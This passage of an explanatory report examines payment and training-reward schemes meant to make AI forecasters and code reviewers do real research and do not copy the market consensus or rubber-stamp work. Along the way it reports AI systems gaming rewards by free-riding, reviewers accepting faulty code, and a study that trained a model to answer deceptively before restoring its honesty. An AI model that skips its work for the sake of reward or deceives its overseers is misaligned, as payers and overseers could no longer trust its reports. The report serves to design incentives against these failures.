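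The cheap signal doesn't have to be informative. Forecasters could all answer yes to every question with an even number of words and no to the rest, and they would earn the same $5. Once everyone else does this, a forecaster who does the research agrees with them only half the time, so they earn nothing on average and lose the $1.40.

Judgments that take little effort often produce more agreement than careful work does. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe students who grade each other's essays. A student judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing style 90% of the time and its length every time. Two students therefore agree 58% of the time on quality, 82% on style and always on length. A payer who rewards agreement above the 50% expected by chance would pay about six times as much for opinions about length as for opinions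 about quality.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers payment rules that use only the forecasters' reports and don't assume a known statistical pattern in them. It proves that no such rule can rule out forecasters coordinating on a shared signal that takes no work to get, because the reports alone don't show which signal they are based on. Suppose this signal and one that takes work can each support a stable pattern of reports. If the effortless signal pays every forecaster at least as well, they all prefer it. This doesn't mean that forecasters will always find a shared signal, and experiments with people have had mixed results. The paper cites several in which participants reported honestly and one in which they coordinated on useless answers.

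### Checking a few answers instead

Gao and colleagues recommend getting trusted answers to a few questions, paying for accuracy on those, and paying a flat fee for the rest. In their main example, teaching assistants regrade some of the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, every general peer-prediction method they examined needs at least as many checks as the flat fee does, even though peer prediction also uses information from the unchecked questions.

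Suppose the payer offers $40 for a correct answer on a checked question. A forecaster who relies on a useless, low-effort signal is right half the time, and one who does research is right 89% of the time, so research adds $15.49 to the expected payment on a checked question. For the unchecked questions, the payer could use either a flat fee or the Dasgupta and Ghosh payment at $10 a point.

| Payment on unchecked questions | What the payer achieves | Share of questions to check |
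|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Research is best whatever the others do | 9% |
| Peer prediction | Everyone earns more if all research than if all copy | 19% |
| Peer prediction | A lone forecaster among copiers gains by doing research | 31% |

A forecaster that does research loses no pay on the unchecked questions under a flat fee, but under peer prediction it loses the $5 it would have earned by agreeing with the copiers. The checks then have to make up for that loss as well as the cost of research.

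Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as wasteful at the scale needed. Their disagreement with Gao and colleagues is mostly about whether forecasters share a signal that takes little effort to get, because without one Dasgupta and Ghosh's method needs no checks. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks and ignore the payments to forecasters, which is reasonable when the reward is a course grade but less so when it is money. A payer can check fewer questions by offering a larger reward for each, but then a forecaster's income depends on which few questions happen to be checked.

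Checking forecasts is harder than checking essays, because the forecaster must not be able to tell which answers the payer will check. If the payer can check only questions that resolve within a month, the forecaster's operator will research those and copy the consensus on the rest. The payer could instead commission an expert study of a random sample of the long-range questions. Gao and colleagues allow the trusted answers used for checking to contain errors, provided they aren't biased and research predicts them better than a signal that takes little effort to obtain, such as the consensus.

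### Paying only for what the cheap signal leaves out

If the payer knows that forecasters can copy the market price, it can stop rewarding them for doing so. In the second step of the Dasgupta and Ghosh method, the payer can use only questions where the price pointed the same way as on the shared question. Copiers agree on those questions too, so the subtraction cancels everything they earn. Suppose the price points to the correct outcome 70% of the time. Two researchers agree on 80% of shared questions and about 55% of different questions with the same price signal, so they earn 0.25 points on average. Research covers its cost once a point is worth more than $5.56. Universal copying is still stable even though it earns nothing, because a lone researcher has no other researcher to agree with.

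This works only for signals the payer can list. Different AI models often make the same mistakes, as the previous section showed, and the payment formula treats a shared mistake the same as a shared discovery. The payer and the operators may both be unable to identify the cause of such a mistake.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose a way to reward expertise when most people will give the same wrong answer. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, but the answer is Maine. Paying people for agreeing with each other encourages even an expert to say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people who know more can also predict what people who know less will say, so they ask each person for an answer and, optionally, for the answers that people who made less effort would give. An expert can answer Maine and predict that others will say Florida, but someone who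 believes the answer is Florida can't know that experts say Maine.

The payment depends on what two people's reports have in common beyond what lower-effort signals already explain, and it is higher for information that takes more effort to get. In one version of the scheme, the payer must know in advance which signals take little effort and which take a lot. In another, the payer can infer this from the reports but needs a large number of questions.

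The central assumption fits a forecaster that starts with the market price and then does research, since such a forecaster can report 0.70 and predict that copiers will report 0.40. The assumption fits less well if the forecaster never sees the price, as in some tests of independent skill. The payer would then have to reveal the price after collecting the main forecast, or find out the copiers' answer some other way.

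### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

In the methods above, forecasters mostly choose between categories such as yes or no. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021, works with probabilities. It divides skilled forecasters into groups and rewards each one for predicting another group's median forecast. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes it as payment for agreement between groups.

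Karger and co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on human forecasters, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. One group simply reported their beliefs, one was paid according to a proper scoring rule, and one was paid according to reciprocal scoring. According to the survey, reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than simple reporting, and slightly but not significantly less accurate forecasts than the proper scoring rule. The two groups paid by score also spent about the same amount of time and consulted about as many sources as each other. This is rare direct evidence that a payment can motivate research even when it doesn't depend on the outcome. However, according to the survey, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a good estimate of the truth than to reciprocal scoring as its inventors define it.

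Sempere, in *Better scoring rules*, objects that the method resembles a Keynesian beauty contest. In Keynes's example, newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose, so they stop asking which faces they find prettiest. Suppose a forecaster finds a filing that justifies 0.70 when the consensus is 0.40, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the other group has found it too. Under the quadratic score, its best report is the median it expects from the other group:

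0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.475.

If the forecaster is certain that the other group will copy the consensus, its best report is 0.40, and the research was a waste of money. This objection is much weaker if the forecaster expects the other group to do the same research. Reciprocal scoring therefore works better for groups of forecasters already known for careful work than for an open tournament full of unknown bots.

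### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score forecasts against one that should be better informed. Forecasters report one at a time, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives the payment from Hanson's market rule, with the final forecast, r, in place of the outcome. A forecaster that moved the price from p to x receives

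b × [r ln(x / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − x) / (1 − p))].

With b at $20, a forecaster that moves the price from 0.40 to 0.70 earns $6.18 if the final forecast is 0.80 and loses $3.84 if it is 0.40.

The final forecaster has seen the earlier reports, so an early forecaster could exaggerate to influence the final forecast, which determines its own payment. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough other forecasters report in between. If each adds independent information, their combined evidence eventually outweighs the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then stable, provided that everyone starts from the same prior and that the forecasters' findings are related only through the truth.

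The payer may need many later forecasters. The paper's formula gives an upper limit on how far the expected final forecast can differ from a forecaster's own belief. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the payer needs 45 later forecasters if each has a clue that is right 70% of the time, or 12 if the clues are right 89% of the time. The real gap may be smaller than this limit. With 45 flat-fee places and an average of 20 scored forecasters, each forecaster has only about a 50% chance of being scored, so the payer would have to double b to keep the same incentive for research.

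Free-riding is a more serious problem. Suppose the later forecasters do no research and accept the latest price. A researcher that moves the price from 0.40 to 0.70 earns $3.68, the same as in a market with a real outcome. But a forecaster that made up the 0.70 would also earn $3.68, and one that made up 0.99 would earn $17.12. The scheme rules out this free-riding by assuming that every forecaster arrives with some information of its own. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of costly effort to future work, along with testing the market on real people or machines.

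They also suggest a safer version, in which a payer who can find enough trusted forecasters puts them at the end of the queue. Inventing a number is then no longer profitable for the earlier forecasters, if they know the trusted ones will do the research. The payer has to hire trusted forecasters for every question, or for enough questions that nobody can tell which ones they will answer.

### Breaking a long forecast into short ones

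A different approach suits questions whose outcome is late but certain to arrive. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, is designed for models that pursue only rewards they will receive soon. The payment here is a training reward. Arun imagines a model that makes excellent one-month forecasts but three-month forecasts that are only polished and persuasive. Its developers could check forecasts against reality only when the answer came within a month, so on longer questions training rewarded answers that looked good at the time.

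The proposal replaces a three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts. In August, the developers ask the model what it will predict in September. In September they ask what it will predict in October, and in October they ask about the event itself. They reward each answer a month after the model gives it.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.40 | 0.55, the September forecast | 0.0225 |
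| 7 September | 0.55 | 0.70, the October forecast | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 0.70 | 1, the outcome in November | 0.0900 |

A good October forecast is the model's honest estimate of the outcome, so a good prediction of that forecast is an honest estimate too, and the same holds for each earlier forecast back to August. Arun compares this to temporal difference learning, a standard training method in which a program adjusts each estimate towards its next one. Recursive forecasting differs mainly in its purpose, which is to give a model that can already forecast well a reason to do so. Arun hopes it could work even before any training.

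The last step has to use the real outcome. Otherwise, the model could give any answer, as long as it kept giving the same one, so the method doesn't work for questions that never resolve. The developers also have to keep control of the rewards until the end, which makes the method unsuitable for forecasting whether AI systems will take that control away. The model must believe that the developers will score it as described, and its forecasts must not influence the result, as a published election forecast might.

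Some errors count only once however long the chain is, while others build up at each step. If the model isn't good at forecasting elections, that weakness enters at the last step and carries over to the earlier forecasts. But suppose the model is biased toward optimism, and at each step reports two points more than it expects to report at the next. Over 12 monthly steps, the first forecast will be 24 points too high. Arun notes that this kind of bias grows steadily under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score.

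Arun expects training to correct such biases, since each creates a visible gap between one forecast and the next, but this might take a while. If honest forecasts typically move by ten points a month, detecting a two-point bias at a single step with the usual 80% power would take about 200 unrelated questions. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows how quickly a model would learn.

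The chain doesn't solve the copying problem either. If the September forecast will just repeat the market price, the August model's best answer is its prediction of the September price, which is roughly today's price. It gets no reward for finding information that won't be reflected in the market price by September. The developers could pass its notes to the September model, so that good research in August also improves later forecasts. The October model is then rewarded for research because its forecast is scored against the real outcome, and the earlier models are rewarded for predicting what that research will show.

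### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models, though on questions with known answers instead of forecasts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score one model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the "expert", predict another model's answer:

score = log probability of the other answer after seeing this one − log probability of the other answer before seeing it.

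Researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that had a high peer-prediction score and one that had a low score. The retraining restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, even though the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. It worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

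Using a small expert may even help. A weaker expert relies more on others' answers than one that can work out the answer itself, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and gets a lower score. In tests of whether scores could separate honest from deceptive models, direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

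The method is less reliable at identifying correct answers. Across several models, peer-prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, and found a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about elections and company filings are arguably closer to the humanities and general knowledge.

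Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. The scoring worked better with a much smaller expert. A group of forecasters that all copy the same price is a milder version of this problem. The payer could show the expert the price first, so that repeating it would add nothing to the expert's predictions, but the experiments didn't test this.

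In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions while three others, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged whether the answers were right. Each judge's reward depended on how its judgments compared with the others', and a program adjusted the judges' probabilities to increase those rewards without retraining the models. The table compares the judges' majority vote with the best of four alternative methods.

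| Benchmark | Best alternative | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Part of the gain came from weak judges moving towards a stronger one. On ARC-Challenge, the best single judge started at 82.9%, and the group finished about four points above that. On MMLU, the group finished eight points above its best judge's starting score. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

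The payment rule is also vulnerable to cheap signals. It splits a batch of questions in two and, for each half and each pair of judges, calculates

(both say right × both say wrong) − (only the first says right × only the second says right),

where each term is a number of questions. It then multiplies the results for the two halves. With four questions in each half, two careful judges who agree 80% of the time earn 3.24 on average if "right" and "wrong" are equally common. Two judges who follow the same cheap signal earn 9.

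Chen and colleagues rule out that problem by assumption. They assume in their proof that the judges' findings are independent once the truth is known, because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes. They also assume that judges "do not incur effort" to form an opinion. The judges in their experiment could not choose between researching an answer and guessing what the other judges would say.

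In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), research has a cost, and each forecaster decides in every round whether to pay for a finding or submit a random answer. The payer starts out knowing nothing about the forecasters' beliefs and gradually learns how little it can pay while keeping them honest. Proofs and simulations support this result, but the model doesn't cover copying a market price, because a forecaster that skips the research can only guess at random.

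Nobody appears to have tested these payments on AI forecasters that can choose between costly research and a free consensus. An experimenter could run this test with questions that have already resolved, provided the models can't find the answers. Each operator would pay for its own searches, see the market price, and receive a payment based only on other forecasts. The experimenter could then check the hidden outcomes to see whether the payments made the forecasts more accurate or only brought them closer together.

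## Rewarding research when training a forecasting model

A developer that trains its own forecaster can use the payment as a training reward instead of offering it to an operator. The same scoring rules apply, but the way training uses them makes some changes to the payment pointless.

### From a score to a reward

Developers train the model on questions about events that happened after its original training data ends, so the outcomes are known but aren't in that data. The model attempts each question several times, often four to sixteen. Each attempt includes any reasoning and searches and ends in a probability. Software scores each probability against the outcome and subtracts the average score for all attempts at that question. It then adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The most common method of this kind is group relative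 policy optimisation (GRPO).

Suppose the consensus is 0.40 and the event happens. A model copies the consensus in two of its four attempts, and in the other two it does some research and reports 0.55 and 0.70. The developer could reward each attempt with its plain quadratic score or with that score minus the consensus's score.

| Forecast | Quadratic score | Minus group average | Score relative to consensus | Minus group average |
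|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.640 | −0.107 | 0 | −0.107 |
| 0.40 | 0.640 | −0.107 | 0 | −0.107 |
| 0.55 | 0.798 | +0.051 | 0.158 | +0.051 |
| 0.70 | 0.910 | +0.163 | 0.270 | +0.163 |

The two "minus group average" columns are identical because all four attempts face the same consensus and the same outcome. Subtracting the consensus's score lowers each attempt's score and the group average by the same amount, so it cancels out. When paying an outside operator, the subtraction saves money without changing the incentive, but in training it has no effect. An attempt that copies the consensus and earns zero will still be reinforced if the other attempts in its group did worse than the consensus.

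If every attempt copies the consensus, all four results are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that has nearly stopped doing research therefore has few chances to learn that research raises its reward. If it does research on one attempt in 50, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts will include any research.

Subtracting the group average is harmless, since Ye and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. But standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can make forecasts overconfident. Suppose the true chance is 0.70 and the model's forecasts are all close to that. The quadratic score pushes the forecast up in proportion to 0.30 when the event happens, and down in proportion to 0.70 when it doesn't. The event happens 70% of the time, so the pushes balance on average. Dividing by the standard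 deviation makes both pushes the same size, so the forecast drifts towards 1 because upward pushes are more frequent.

This happens in practice. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues found that dividing worsened both the Brier score and the log score, whichever they trained on, but barely changed how often the model's top answer was right.

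### Charging the model for research

Since a model in training doesn't pay for its own computation, the developer has to put any charge for research into the reward:

reward = 1 − (forecast − outcome)² − charge × tokens used

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the running example, research raises the expected quadratic score by 0.045. If it uses 20,000 tokens, it breaks even at a charge of

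0.045 / 20,000 = 0.00000225,

or 2.25 millionths of a point per token. Any higher charge teaches the model to copy.

The charge for each token should be the token's price divided by V, the amount the payer gains from removing one unit of squared error. If tokens cost $10 per million and V is $100, the charge should be 0.1 millionths of a point, far below the break-even level. If V is only $4, the charge should be 2.5 millionths, and the model will learn to copy. That is the right result, because the research would cost 20 cents and be worth 18.

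Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, has published prices that allow a similar calculation for reasoning. Its Foresight V4 model has a Brier score of 0.1737 in low-effort mode, which costs about a third of a cent per forecast. With fuller reasoning, it scores 0.1633 and costs roughly 2 cents per forecast. By the company's figures, the extra reasoning is worth buying if V is above about $1.60.

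A charge can discourage research even when it is below the break-even level. The charge applies every time the model does research, but the benefit of research depends on luck. At half the break-even charge, research still has an average advantage of 0.0225 per question, but detecting it reliably would take about 580 questions, compared with 145 with no charge. It might therefore be better for a developer to train without a charge first and add one later.

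None of the published reward formulas for the forecasters in this section includes such a penalty, yet training still changed how much work the models did. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that chooses its own searches, and its attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Some of those attempts were useless because the model often tried to exceed its limit of three searches. The trained model also repeated fewer searches that had found nothing.

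Their reward does penalize research indirectly, because a model that runs out of turns without submitting a forecast receives 0.55. In the running example, a copier's expected reward is 0.76 and a researcher's is 0.805, so research would lose its advantage if it raised the risk of not submitting by about 18 percentage points. The untrained model submitted a forecast only 79% of the time, so finishing sooner could raise its reward a lot.

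The choice of score can also change how much a model writes. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the untrained model used an average of 663 tokens per answer. Training on the log score reduced this to 454, and training on the Brier score raised it to 1,089. The two trained models were almost equally accurate. These averages come from one training run per score, so some of the difference in length may be chance.

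### Making copying less rewarding

Subtracting the consensus's score has no effect, so the developer has to change what the model sees, which questions it gets, or how much the reward differs between answers.

| Change | Has anyone tested it in training? |
|---|---|
| Withhold the price | Many developers do this, but the studies here don't measure its effect on research |
| Choose questions with uncertain prices | Used, but not compared with training on all questions |
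| Rescale or reshape the reward | Tested for other scores, but not for a V-shaped rule centred on the price |
| Ask for a forecast before showing the price | Apparently not |

Withholding the market price removes the easiest way to get a good score without research. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, the models' Brier scores were all between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding it worsened scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for leading commercial models and by about 0.04 for the smaller model the researchers trained. Research might recover that loss, so a model has more to gain from research when it can't see the price.

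However, much of that research may only rediscover information already in the price, which is worth nothing to a payer who can see the price. Training also did little to help the model forecast without the price. Removing it made the model's forecasts worse by about as much after training as before.

Research can improve a forecast more when the price is far from 0 or 1, so training on such questions allows a higher penalty per token. If the price is well calibrated, a 20,000-token search that settles the question breaks even at a penalty of 2.4 millionths of a point per token when the price is 0.05, and at 12 millionths when it is 0.40. Afifi and colleagues trained only on questions priced between 0.10 and 0.90.

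Multiplying the whole score by ten would make the charge matter less to the model, just as cutting the charge to a tenth would. Without a charge, the multiplication only makes each training step larger, and it has no effect if the developer divides scores by their standard deviation.

Changing the shape of the score has a larger effect. The V-shaped rule with a 25% quadratic share raises the gain from research from 0.045 to 0.136, so the break-even charge rises to 6.8 millionths of a point per token. The developer needs the price to calculate this reward but doesn't have to show it to the model. The closest published test is in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, which trained a model on a score that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.50. That model wrote the longest answers, averaging 2,692 tokens, but was the least accurate of the five trained models. The score it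 was trained on ignores the price, so the result doesn't rule out the V-shaped rule, but it does show that longer answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

Adding a reward for effort can work without making the model dishonest. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives a name and the probability that it is right. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, so the reward gave the model little incentive to offer a name. It answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They then added a point for every correct name, which raises the average reward for that guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability,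 so the model still does best by reporting its probability honestly.

The developer could combine some of these advantages by rewarding a forecast made before the model sees the price and a revised forecast made afterward. The model couldn't copy the price in its first forecast, and it would still learn to use the price in its second. If the developer rewarded only the second, the model could skip the research and wait for the price.

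### What trained forecasters have achieved

The AI forecasters of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in whether the model gathers its own evidence. Most early designs gave the model a fixed set of news. *FutureWorld* (2026), a proposal for training on live questions, says this leaves information gathering "entirely untrained". Training can then improve how the model reads evidence, but not how it searches for it.

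Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes one such design. The forecasting startup Mantic ran its research system on about 10,000 questions, saved the results, and trained an open model with 120 billion parameters to forecast from them. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. This put it marginally ahead of the best general models tested. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added three points instead of seven.

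Lightning Rod Labs has published several models of this type. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size without this training scored 0.211. Lightning Rod Labs also tested a similar model, Foresight-32B, on 251 live Polymarket questions, where no later news could leak into the prompts. It reports that a later version, Foresight V3, reached first place on the live benchmark Prophet Arena. Because Prophet Arena gives every model the same information, the ranking measures how well a model uses evidence, not how well it finds it.

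AlphaBet and the model from Afifi and colleagues do search during training, so the reward can affect how they research.

| Model | Training questions | Source of evidence | Price in the input? | Result against the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | About 110,000 | News headlines | None mentioned | Worse (0.190 against 0.151) |
| Foresight-32B | Under 10,000 | Supplied news | No | Worse (0.199 against 0.170) |
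| OpenForecaster | About 54,000 | Up to five news passages | None mentioned | Not reported |
| Mantic's model | About 10,000 | Research saved before training | Not stated | Not reported |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 events | Its own searches | No | Worse |
| Afifi and colleagues' model | 2,113 | Its own searches | No | Worse (0.254 against 0.189) |

The last column shows Brier scores. None of the four models compared with the price beat it. Before training, AlphaBet typically gave the actual outcome about half as much probability as the crowd did. It improved a lot with training, but still typically gave the outcome a third less probability than the crowd did.

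Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256, at about 5% of the cost, but a 0.002 gap over 265 questions is far too small to show which is better. Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. On the 104 questions priced between 0.30 and 0.70, their model also did worse than the market, 0.274 to 0.232. The training may have made the model less overconfident, but its research didn't produce useful forecasts on these questions.

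The 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts may still have contained some information that market prices missed. In a simulation, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had the model bet on one share in each of 1,265 markets. It made $52 after small trading costs, compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1, which had no such training. Since o1 also made a profit, the training can't explain all of the model's gain.

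Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether rewards improve research itself. They saved the articles that AlphaBet found before and after training and gave both sets to the same models. Every model, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, forecast better from the articles found after training. Their scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. When Ye and colleagues kept the articles the same and replaced the untrained model with the trained one, the score improved by about 0.06. Better research therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gain, and the rest came from turning the evidence into better probabilities.

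Training a model on fixed evidence may even make it do less research later. Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to the model they used for AlphaBet, then let it search for itself. It made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

### Using the consensus as the target

A good forecast can score worse than a careless one because luck affects every outcome. Some developers avoid this noise by rewarding the model for matching the market price.

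Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models this way on the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. Levy gave the models news summaries and used the price only as the training target. Eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the price or something close to it, but that is too few to explain the results. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Levy instead rewarded models for predicting outcomes, they came to answer 50% to every question.

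Levy originally blamed the noise in the outcomes, but added in an October 2026 note that dividing by the standard deviation also weakened the outcome-based experiments. The other models in this section learned from outcomes, usually with more questions and without that division, so noise alone doesn't make outcome training impossible.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the choice between rewarding a model against outcomes and against prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. The bias matters most when the goal is research. If a model finds evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.70 when the price is 0.40, it loses 0.09 for reporting 0.70 under a quadratic reward for matching the price. Training on prices can teach a weak model to reconstruct the consensus without seeing it, but it penalises the model for improving on that consensus.

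Metaculus had a similar problem when it tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to the crowd's. The new prompt did better than the original when Metaculus scored both against the crowd forecast, but it did worse in the live fall 2025 tournament. Over about 350 questions, it averaged 2.76 points a question, while the original averaged 4.71. Metaculus suggests several possible reasons, which it hasn't tested, including out-of-date crowd forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions.

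Sometimes developers can reduce the noise without using the consensus. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the model according to who won didn't work and damaged its reasoning. They then rewarded it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions in past games, and a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market. This method needs many comparable past cases, which exist for football but not for most questions about elections or company filings.

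### Promising the model a reward

A developer could also offer the model a reward in the prompt instead of training it. The experiments with money, tips and preferred outcomes described in the first section found little or no effect. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and co-authors likewise found that neither tips nor threats generally made a significant difference to models' scores on difficult multiple-choice tests. Tips and threats sometimes changed the answers to individual questions, but unpredictably.

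A training reward can work even if the model doesn't care about rewards. The model may never see its score. Software scores each attempt, then changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model may therefore search carefully because careful searches scored well in training. Promising a reward in a prompt doesn't change the model, so it works only if the model already responds to promises.

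The difference shows when a habit from training is no longer the best way to score well. In one example from Afifi and colleagues, their trained model could look up the market price but didn't. It researched whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June and answered 20%, when the market's 11% would have scored better. A model trying to maximise its score would probably have checked the price. But this was a single run, and the model's average score improved when the price was available, so it must have used the price on other questions.

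Some models may still come to pursue reward for its own sake, and recursive forecasting is designed for that case. A developer could look for such reward-seeking by changing the scoring rule described in the prompt and seeing whether the model does more or less research.

A developer could also train a model to respond to stated payments. During training, each prompt would state a different charge per token, and the software would deduct that charge from the reward for every token the model used. The model could then learn to research more when the charge is low and to copy the consensus when it is high. After training, a payer could influence how much the model researches by stating its own charge in the prompt. None of the forecasting experiments described here tried this.

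## Getting AI reviewers to check work instead of agreeing

Developers also use AI systems to review work, especially code, that other AI systems produced. A verdict such as "this code is faulty" is a forecast of what a thorough check would find, so the payer can score it like any other forecast. A reviewer can skip the check by giving the usual verdict, just as a forecaster can skip research by copying the consensus. If 2% of items are faulty, a reviewer that accepts everything without looking is right 98% of the time.

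### Why rare faults make checking unprofitable

Suppose 2% of items are faulty, a check always finds the truth and costs the reviewer's operator 50 cents, and the payer offers at most K dollars per item. Under any scoring rule, a lazy reviewer can skip the check and submit the report that a careful one would submit after finding nothing wrong. The two then earn the same on sound items, and their payments differ by at most K on faulty ones. Checking therefore earns at most 0.02K more per item on average, so K must be at least $25 to cover the check.

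A better scoring rule hardly helps. The V-shaped rule reaches the limit of 0.02K, but the quadratic score already achieves 0.0196K.

A developer that trains its own reviewer has a similar problem. If the model accepts a sound item on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing from that item. Once it accepts everything by habit, only the flawed items, one in 50, give it a chance to learn that checking earns more reward.

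AI reviewers often lean towards accepting work, even when nobody pays them. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. They recognised over 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, each judge on one panel accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw, excluding one model's answers. High agreement can hide this tendency. A panel in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) almost always agreed with a grammar benchmark, but it flagged only 1.7% of the sentence pairs when it should have flagged 5.5%.

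Other AI reviewers reject too much. Those in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed bugs in chip designs but routinely rejected correct designs. None of these studies varied the reward, so the habit of agreeing or rejecting too much may come from training or prompts.

AI reviewers seem to catch more faults when they do more work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to the web framework Django at three effort settings. All the patches passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong.

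| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The evidence for an improvement was statistically convincing for Opus and Haiku but not for Sonnet. It also depends on how strictly one defines "wrong". For 32 of the 55 patches, the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks, and if those patches are excluded, the improvement is no longer established for any model.

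### Planting known faults

The payer can make faults more common by mixing in items it knows are faulty. The table starts from 1,000 real items, of which 20 are faulty.

| Share of faulty items | Faults to plant | K needed for a 50-cent check | Extra checking cost per real item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | $25.00 | $0 |
| 5% | 32 | $10.00 | $0.02 |
| 10% | 89 | $5.00 | $0.04 |
| 20% | 225 | $2.50 | $0.11 |
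| 50% | 960 | $1.00 | $0.48 |

Planting faulty items doesn't lower the average payment per item. Under the V-shaped rule, a careful reviewer expects $1 an item whether K is $25 and 2% of items are faulty or K is $2.50 and 20% are faulty. But with planting, the payer no longer has to promise $25 for a single verdict, and the operator's income depends much less on rare finds.

If the check is unreliable, the gain under the V-shaped rule is

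share of faulty items × K × (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, Shen and colleagues' reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. If 20% of items are faulty, a reviewer with those rates gains only 0.066K by checking, so K must be about $7.60 to cover a 50-cent check. The reviews in the study were much cheaper, averaging 9 cents for Opus.

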